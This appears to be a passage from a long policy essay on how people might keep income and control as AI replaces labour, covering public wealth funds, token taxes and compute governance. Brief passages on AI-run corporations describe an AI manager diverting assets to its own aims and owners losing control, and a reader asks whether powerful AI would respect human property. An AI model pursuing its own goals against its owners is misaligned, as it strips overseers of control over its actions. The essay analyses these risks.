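| 50 | 11% | 11.5 times |

The first group gets richer every year, and its share barely changes for the first decade. By the time the change in its share is obvious, the group has little time left to respond.

But the result depends on the first group never buying the faster-growing assets. If that group held half its money in them, it would earn 12.5% and keep its majority for about 71 years. If everyone could buy them, buyers would bid up the price until the returns were similar. A gap this large can last only if something keeps most people out, such as a law, a high minimum investment or a lack of information.

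Equal returns would not fully protect people who live on their capital, because they have to spend some of it, while an AI-run business with no household to support could reinvest everything. If people started with 99% of all capital and both groups earned 10% a year, but people spent enough that their capital grew by only 6%, they would lose their majority after about 124 years.

### Who can buy shares in AI companies

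US rules have long limited most sales of shares in private companies to "accredited investors", broadly people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home. Duvenaud's point about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI relied on these rules.

Since then, at least two of the three have become available to ordinary savers. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026. This was the first of three huge share sales expected from AI companies that year, according to *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026). Its founder, Elon Musk, kept control, according to *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (Space Daily, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*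 (Ortutay, 2026).

Many people now own such shares without having chosen them. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reported that some index funds had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days. This partly answers Millidge's doubts about index funds, but the funds could buy only once the company was already enormous. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, six months before the public could buy its shares, so early investors had already collected much of the gain. Index funds may also overpay. The research firm Morningstar thought SpaceX was worth $780 billion, less than half of what the offering implied.

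### Inequality once capital replaces labour

Opening the stock market to everyone does little for people with no money to invest. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses the Gini coefficient to show how unequal ownership already is. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% owned no shares.

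Poorer households also tend to own assets that are ill-suited to an automated economy. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. A cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and it isn't a luxury that the very rich would compete to buy.

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their essay, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. Extra hammers are of little use without more people to swing them, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. But if robots can use the hammers, this limit on inequality disappears.

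If everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. Fewer people own the most productive assets, so Trammell and Patel suggest a figure such as 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But they expect savings and returns to differ, which would widen the gap further. Companies whose value lies in secret technology are hard for outsiders to assess, so they can often raise money on better terms from large private investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. If a few people eventually held nearly all the wealth, companies would have little reason to go public to raise the small amounts held by everyone else.

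Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up partly by using imported equipment to make their workers more productive, which they could no longer do if equipment didn't need workers.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. They also suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to go public. These changes would narrow the gap in returns but wouldn't help people who start with no capital.

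Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. He found it hard to keep track of the assumptions behind these claims, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. The claim about labour's share depends on full automation. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share could even rise if some important work still needed people.

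Relying on private capital also assumes that property rights will hold. A reader of Millidge's essay asked why very powerful AI would respect human property if it disliked the results, and added that most people would probably also find the distribution unfair and try to change it. Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy could survive. They suggest that people might keep real power through their ability to cause destruction, even after production no longer needed them, though they hope it would take far less than crippling the world.

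### Could AI systems own property?

Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as capital that belongs to people, so wealth ends up with a few human owners. In Millidge's account, AI systems build up their own wealth, and they would need some way to hold it because the law does not currently let an AI system own property. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other US companies are registered, also requires company directors to be human.

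*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, as a way to make AI agents accountable. Agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may be unable to tell which one caused some harm. The person harmed could sue the A-corp instead. People would own the A-corp and have to register as its owners, but AI systems would run it, and it could hold property and sign contracts in its own name.

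The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key. Whoever held the key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as approving purchases of up to $100.

Legally, the owner could still take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect that some owners would do so if the AI spent money on its own aims. But the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. This could become the kind of leak that Millidge describes, even if AI systems never gained the right to own anything.

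An owner could also lose control without losing any legal rights. A-corps that paid large dividends would have less to reinvest, so the largest might eventually be those whose owners interfered least. Arbel and colleagues favour limiting owners' losses, in most cases, to the amount they invested, as with ordinary companies. This would encourage people to use A-corps but give them less reason to watch what the AI was doing.

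Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that, without A-corps, there is a good chance the gains from automation would go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps, and voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. But people's position would then depend on their political power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as governments need people less.

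### Ownership and the four tests

Owning capital gives people an income in proportion to what they own, and a say in companies where their shares carry votes that can affect decisions. People without capital get neither. Shareholders can also threaten to sell, but this has little effect if other buyers are waiting or the company does not need their money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic, for example, has $131 billion in hand.

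Shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims against companies far richer than they are, and on honest accounts to show what they own. If they use AI advisers, the advisers must serve the shareholders and not the firm that sells the advice. Owners who no longer work would also have little leverage over a government that decided to take their property.

The biggest advantage of this proposal is that anyone with savings can start alone. But investments that benefit each owner may weaken owners as a group. Many aristocrats gained by backing the industries that displaced their class. Similarly, an investor today might earn more from a company run entirely by AI than from one that insists on human managers. Founders who give the public real voting power risk losing control of their company, and if a country required them to give it, AI companies might register elsewhere.

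People can sell shares in seconds, but if nobody paid wages, a family that had spent its capital could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets. Votes can be just as hard to recover. In a company with one vote per share, shareholders can replace the directors by majority vote. At Anthropic, the founders' controlling share disappears only after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, the trust would continue to choose most of the directors, because its share has no expiry date.

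## Public funds and taxes on AI

Private ownership does nothing for people who have no capital. A public wealth fund could include them, because it holds shares or other assets for the whole public and may pay a dividend. If the mill town's council owned half of the mill, it could give every resident part of the profits and vote on how much water the mill took. But residents would depend on the council for both their payments and their influence over the water.

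### How Norway and Alaska run their funds

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares. The fund invests only outside Norway and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company, so it can rarely decide a vote alone.

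Norway's parliament spends the fund's money through the state budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. Since 2017, its guideline has been to take about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly what the investments are expected to earn after inflation. At the fund's present size, that is about $11,700 per citizen a year. A parliamentary majority could take more, since the guideline is not part of the constitution.

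Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund but not the annual dividend the fund pays residents. Since 1976 it has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, and politicians cannot spend this principal unless voters change the constitution. But the legislature can spend the investment earnings by a simple majority. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending.

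The dividend from Alaska's fund was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders that cites Alaska as a precedent. The fund is worth $89 billion, according to a summary of the bill. Five percent of that would be about $6,000 per resident, but most of what the state withdraws now pays for public services, because Alaska has no income tax and its oil revenue has shrunk.

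### Sanders's bill for a 50% stake

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

Each of these companies would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% of it would then own 5%. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to its staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

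The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including the class that carries most of the votes at some companies. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second copy of the single share that gives its founders their voting majority.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Sanders's office, calls the listed candidates bipartisan. The bill limits each party to four seats, but the minority party would write none of the lists. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them during that time only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal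 Trade Commission have the same legal protection, and Trump dismissed two of them in 2025 without citing any of those grounds.

The commission would also choose company directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and each company loses least from slowing down when its rivals do too. His bill may make such a slowdown harder to arrange, because it forbids the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in a way that coordinates how they compete.

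| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the assets | Oil revenue | Part of the state's mineral royalties | New shares that AI companies must issue |
| Who votes the shares | The central bank | A state corporation | Seven commissioners |
| Who sets the payout | Parliament, with a guideline of 3% | The legislature, up to about 5% | Congress, up to 5% |
| Who can spend the capital | Parliament | The state, if voters change the constitution | Congress, if it changes the law |
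| Assets per person | $390,000 | $120,000 | $20,600 |

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. If it paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million people would receive

$7 trillion × 4% ÷ 340 million ≈ $820

His office assumes 5%, which gives a little over $1,000. Either sum would help a poor family but could not replace a wage. To pay everyone $40,000 a year at 4%, the fund would need $340 trillion, almost 50 times as much.

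The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress would decide how to divide the money, and the bill would give nobody a right to it.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none, and under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell shares. If the companies paid dividends of 1% and the commission chose to sell shares to cover the other 4%, the public's stake would shrink from 50% to about 33% in ten years, and the public would lose voting power as a result.

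Income and votes could also be separated, as they are with some of Anthropic's shares. If the public's half of the equity were in non-voting shares, it would pay the same $820 but give the public no say. With voting shares in companies that paid no dividends, the commission would have its full power, but households would receive no money. Even with both income and votes, a citizen who disliked what an AI company was doing would have to elect politicians to appoint commissioners, who would choose directors to instruct the managers.

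### The Trump administration and voluntary stakes

Donald Trump has also said that the public should have a stake in AI. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, and in his second term the government has taken holdings in Intel, US Steel and several other companies. In June 2026 he announced a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich".

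He has not said how large the stake should be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" (giving people assets) to handing out cash. Fortune (2026) describes a split within the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

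OpenAI was in early talks in July about giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A yearly payout of 4% of the stake's value would give each American $5.

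In November, SpaceX (2026) went further with the idea of individual accounts by promising one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to match the gift. According to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two pledges are worth about $18 billion, or roughly $250 per American child if every child had an account. Other shareholders pay for the company's half through dilution, and Musk cannot hand over his shares until June 2027 (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). Because Musk controls SpaceX, the shares will give the children almost no say in the company.

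Supporters of Sanders's approach, writing for the LPE Project, a forum on law and political economy, distrust voluntary deals. They expect companies to negotiate privately, offering non-voting stakes in return for weaker regulation. A later administration could also cancel a contract without asking the public.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Liam Byrne propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy diversified long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy. It would therefore be less exposed than Sanders's fund to a fall in AI shares, but would probably own too little of any AI company to influence it. OpenAI also suggests relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains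 and company profits. It warns that the gains from AI could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

Anthropic would wait for signs of trouble. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy in June 2026. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments might need a basic income, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties its measures to the unemployment rate:

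- At about 5%, every child would receive a capital account at birth, and workers would get wage insurance and help with training.
- At about 10%, the government would expand unemployment insurance.
- Above historic highs, it would consider new taxes, a basic income and wealth funds.

Unemployment is a poor trigger for sharing capital. In Restrepo's model, everybody keeps working while labour's share of income falls towards zero, so the third stage might never begin. If it did, workers would already have lost much of their leverage to demand a fund.

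Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the companies that have proposed a wealth fund. But the idea appears on an Anthropic page that collects suggestions from outside researchers, and Anthropic notes there that these suggestions do not necessarily represent its positions.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. The state would negotiate a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. Electricity is the clearest example. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the British grid, and companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some equity to connect five years sooner. Byrne's plan is closer to Norway's position than Sanders's is, because the state would be charging for something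 it controls. But it would have to make these deals while companies still need the connections.

### What has become law

None of these funds exists. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Trump's order did not create a fund either. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that an executive order cannot do so. Trump Accounts are law, but nothing requires AI companies to put shares in them.

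The public seems keener than Congress. In a July 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc cautions that the wording of such questions can affect the answers. People might be less enthusiastic if they learned that the fund would also take half of the AI shares in their pension, and few voters have heard a campaign against the idea.

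### When taxes on pay stop being enough

A government could also tax AI and spend the money directly, and it may have to if a falling labour share erodes its taxes on pay. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood derived a limit in 2025, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use in their case for a new tax on AI. If s is the labour share, the most that taxes on pay can raise, as a fraction of the economy's output, is

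s / (1 + εs)

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) measures how much taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the results are:

| Labour share | Most that taxes on pay could raise | What an average tax rate of 30% would raise |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 42% of output | 16% of output |
| 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% |

A government that spent 30% of output could not fund itself by taxing pay alone, at any tax rate, once the labour share fell below about 35%. In practice, it would have difficulty much sooner. To reach the 42% in the first row, it would have to take almost four-fifths of everyone's pay.

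Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labour's share of income falls sharply, but people still do most of the consuming. Governments can then tax what people buy, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or public payments, without weakening the incentive to invest. In the second stage, AI systems produce and consume most resources, and governments have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take each year.

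Nobody knows how soon the US government will face this problem. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds have proposed a commission that, according to Warner's office, would estimate federal revenue five and ten years ahead and judge whether AI is likely to raise or lower it.

### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues favour a token tax for the first stage. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill.

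The main attraction of a token tax is that it is hard to avoid by moving abroad, because it depends on where the customer is. A multinational can transfer its software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report its profits there, or run its models in foreign data centres, but neither changes where its customers are. When somebody in Greece pays for an answer from a computer in Iceland, Greece collects the tax, even though it has no leading AI company of its own.

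A tax on tokens would be difficult to collect. Companies could under-report tokens, pass off one model as another, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the counts. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, inspectors would look inside the company's systems. The first two methods still need research, so for now a government would have to start with inspections. A firm could also avoid the cloud by running a freely available model on its own machines. To find such firms, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

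Their design also has a gap. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use. A mill that replaced its managers with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, although most of the tax base that governments stand to lose is in such jobs.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a more efficient model does the same work with fewer calculations. If a company halves the computation behind an answer, a tax on computation raises half as much, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition makes companies pass the saving on to customers, the token tax also raises half as much, unless people buy twice as many tokens.

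Large countries could also block it. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, could withstand this pressure better than one country alone.

### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven objects that a government with shares in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, because it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment at 4% would drop from about $820 to $740. Voters would notice the smaller cheque more easily than an accident the rule prevented. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies are interested in public stakes partly because a government that shares their profits has less reason to restrain them or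 let competitors in.

The bill tries to limit the government's conflict of interest by separating the owner from the regulators. Commissioners could not hold AI shares, would have to publish their votes every quarter, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. They would also have a duty to promote public safety. These rules might keep the commission honest, but they would not bind Congress, which would write the safety laws and spend the fund's income. Norway has less of a conflict because its fund invests in thousands of foreign companies. Copying Norway would mean giving up the large stakes that make the commission powerful.

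Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, regards the bill as a seizure of property. DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska, by contrast, invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from the work of hundreds of millions of people without paying them. That is a reason to compensate those people, but it does not show why the right amount is half of the company, or why a maker of data-centre hardware should owe the same as a company that trained on their books. A company that grew slightly past the $200 million threshold would lose half of its equity, so founders might keep their companies below it or start them in another country.

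People may also come to depend on whoever controls the payment, as they can in oil states. One way to reduce this risk is to give each person a legal right to their own shares or account, as Bessent's plan and Anthropic's capital accounts would. A government can cut a dividend with one line in a budget, as Alaska's governor showed, but emptying millions of private accounts would be open confiscation. However, individual owners can sell their shares, and a hundred million people with a few shares each would find it far harder to block a company's plan than seven commissioners with half the votes.

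AI shares may also fall. Sanders's office says that the companies would then bear the losses, since the government would have paid nothing for its stake. The Treasury would indeed not lose any money it had spent, but households that had come to count on $820 would receive about $410 if the shares lost half their value. But AI shares would probably do best if AI replaced most workers, which is when people would most need the income. That makes the shares better insurance for workers than their volatility suggests.

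### The four tests

A dividend gives people money to spend but no influence over the company that earns it. Sanders's bill gives that influence to the commissioners, and citizens have it only through elections. A token tax gives influence to the legislature, which can raise the rate or exempt uses of AI that it wants to encourage. Individual accounts give people something they own but very little influence over companies.

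All of these measures depend on the state. The commission needs courts that will protect its members from dismissal, and a tax needs officials who can check what AI companies report. Elections also have to work, because Congress could redirect the payout or change the fund's rules at any time. A public fund therefore protects people least when the government no longer needs them, which is when they would need the fund most.

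A country acting alone would risk much more with some of these policies than with others. Under Sanders's bill, American companies that moved their registration abroad but kept their managers in the country would still count as American. However, the bill could not stop investors from backing new companies elsewhere. A token tax would give companies less reason to leave, since it is charged where their customers are, but a large country might respond with tariffs if a small one adopted it. Britain would lose little by setting up Byrne's fund as long as companies wanted its electricity badly enough to accept the terms.

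Legislatures can repeal a tax or change its rate from one year to the next, but public ownership is hard to regain once given up. A later Congress could sell the whole stake in a few months to cover a deficit. To get it back, Congress would have to buy the shares at market price or pass the same law again, over the opposition of companies that might by then be far richer and employ far fewer voters.

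## Democratic control of computing power

Taxes and public shares give people a claim on the money AI earns. A government could instead control compute, which every AI system needs to run. If the mill town's council owned the data centre that ran the mill's AI, it could threaten to switch the machines off until the mill's owner took less water from the river. The workers had similar leverage when they could strike, but residents would have to use this leverage through the council.

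### Why compute is a possible point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than the data and algorithms AI also needs. Anyone who has a copy of the data or algorithms can make another. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, and a supplier can refuse to deliver them or cut off a customer who rents them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Only a few firms can design and make the most advanced chips, so a rule that binds those firms affects nearly everyone who wants to train a leading model.

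These properties also make it easy to exclude the public, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. The chips' owners can meter their use and deny others access, so sharing them takes deliberate effort.

Between the chip factory and the user, different people decide at each stage:

| Stage | Who decides now | Where the public has some say |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Governments license exports |
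| Data centre | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Planning authorities and electricity regulators can refuse or delay a site |
| Model | The developer | The US administration in effect approves the release of advanced models |
| User | The developer or cloud company, which sets prices and terms | Customers can switch to another product |

Elected politicians already argue over the first stage. According to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, the Trump administration allowed companies to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with a bill that would require Congress to review such export licences.

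Chips are hard to track in practice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in 2026 that he had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to a firm called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December members of Congress questioned him about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through that firm, and he said he had been unaware of it. If the seller does not know where its chips are, a regulator will need its own inspectors or records. Cloud companies could supply some of those records because they know who rents their machines, and they can also disconnect customers who break the rules.

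### Rules on who may train or run large models

A government can leave compute in private hands and regulate what companies do with it. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals to do this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
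|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act's main weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures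 would take 18 months to start.

Limits of this kind would "pace the frontier", a phrase from an open letter that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. They would prefer an international agreement but think the United States could start alone. They think this would also slow China, because American models would be less capable and Chinese companies would have less to learn from them and less to steal.

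Under all three bills, officials would decide who may release a model by applying rules that Congress had voted on in outline. Citizens would have only indirect influence over those officials. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, voters choose the president, who chooses the commerce secretary, who appoints the under secretary heading the new regulator. People could also comment on draft regulations before they took effect. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so people who failed to get stronger rules at the federal level could seek them from their state government.

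The regulator might not be able to use its powers to protect people's bargaining power. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that helped thousands of firms replace their workers would not cause such an incident. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could slow that process, but a regulator that used them to protect bargaining power would probably have to defend the decision in court.

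It would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement to test models works only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every release. The paper suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would.

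### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

Regulators usually decide which models a law covers by the number of calculations used to train them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The number is easy to state, and companies know it before they start training. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

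Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it needs

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with less than 3% of the compute, far below the threshold. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the developer would need a ninth of the compute. Sixfold yearly gains would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 15 during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

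Training-compute thresholds are already out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. On those figures, the July text would not have covered several of the most capable models. The text also lets the regulator raise the threshold but never lower it, even though the regulator must consider efficiency gains when setting it.

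Kaplan thinks algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms and to serve their customers. So a limit on all the compute a company uses would be harder to outgrow than a limit on a single training run. The SAFE AI Act's power over "inputs" to development could support a limit on total compute.

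People could also get around the rules by using models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one was about six months behind. A rule that stopped American companies from selling a certain capability might therefore keep it from the public for only a few months. The delay could be longer if other countries had similar rules, or if the pause also slowed the developers of downloadable models, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

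### Pausing data centres

People who live near a planned data centre can sometimes stop it through much simpler legal means. The company needs land, water, a grid connection and usually a permit, and local politicians have to answer to voters about all of them.

In 2026 this opposition reached legislatures. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed safeguards. In April, Maine's legislature voted for a temporary ban on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that wanted the jobs and tax revenue.

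A pause gives residents leverage close to what workers have, because the company needs something from them. But a town can rarely count on every other town refusing too, so the company may build elsewhere. A pause also leaves existing data centres running and makes them more valuable, which helps the companies that already have the most. It works best as a threat that a state can use to bargain. A state that controls the grid connection could offer to lift the pause in return for a share of the compute. Byrne proposes that Britain make a similar offer in return for a share of the profits.

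### Publicly owned compute

Governments can also buy chips themselves. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools supercomputers across its member countries. Since its rules changed in 2024, it has also run "AI Factories" that let European researchers and companies train AI on these supercomputers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing and data from government agencies and private partners.

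Public supercomputers are small compared with private ones. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC supercomputer, opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 advanced chips, while one data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 that year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. The task force that designed the US research resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years, while Anthropic's estimated compute commitments are $800 billion, about 300 times as much. The EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but private companies are still adding capacity too.

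The gap matters less for some purposes than these figures suggest. If each of JUPITER's chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the machine could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer operations than that. But no one else could use JUPITER during those four months, and a company would also have used a lot of compute on experiments before it knew what to train.

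Citizens have little say in how these programmes allocate computing time. Administrators decide who is eligible for the US resource and who gets time on it, with advice from a committee. In Europe, applicants compete for time under rules agreed by the European Commission and the participating governments. Garrido-Merchán concludes that neither programme lets users govern themselves. A voter in Portugal who wanted more computing time for local hospitals would have to persuade the Portuguese government, which would then have to persuade the other governments.

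Public ownership of the chips also does not determine who owns what they produce. If a company trains a model on a public supercomputer and keeps the weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), the public has paid for the company's advantage. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, an essay by Lovén (2026), argues that half a remedy can be worse than none, because powerful companies adapt to whichever half exists. Open weights without public compute help mainly those who own chips, and public compute that runs only closed models makes its administrators the new gatekeepers. Lovén proposes linking the two, for instance by requiring anyone who trains a model on public machines to publish the weights.

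### A compute allowance for each citizen

An equal allowance would take the decision away from administrators. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a version he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or give to a cause such as cancer research.

The allocation rule is simple. Each citizen gets an equal share of computing power, just as each gets one vote, and decides how to use it, so no committee ranks applicants. But somebody still has to decide how large the total is and who supplies it. In Altman's version that could be the company, which would then have the same power as the mill owner who pays every household. If a law fixed the total instead, citizens could change it only through elections.

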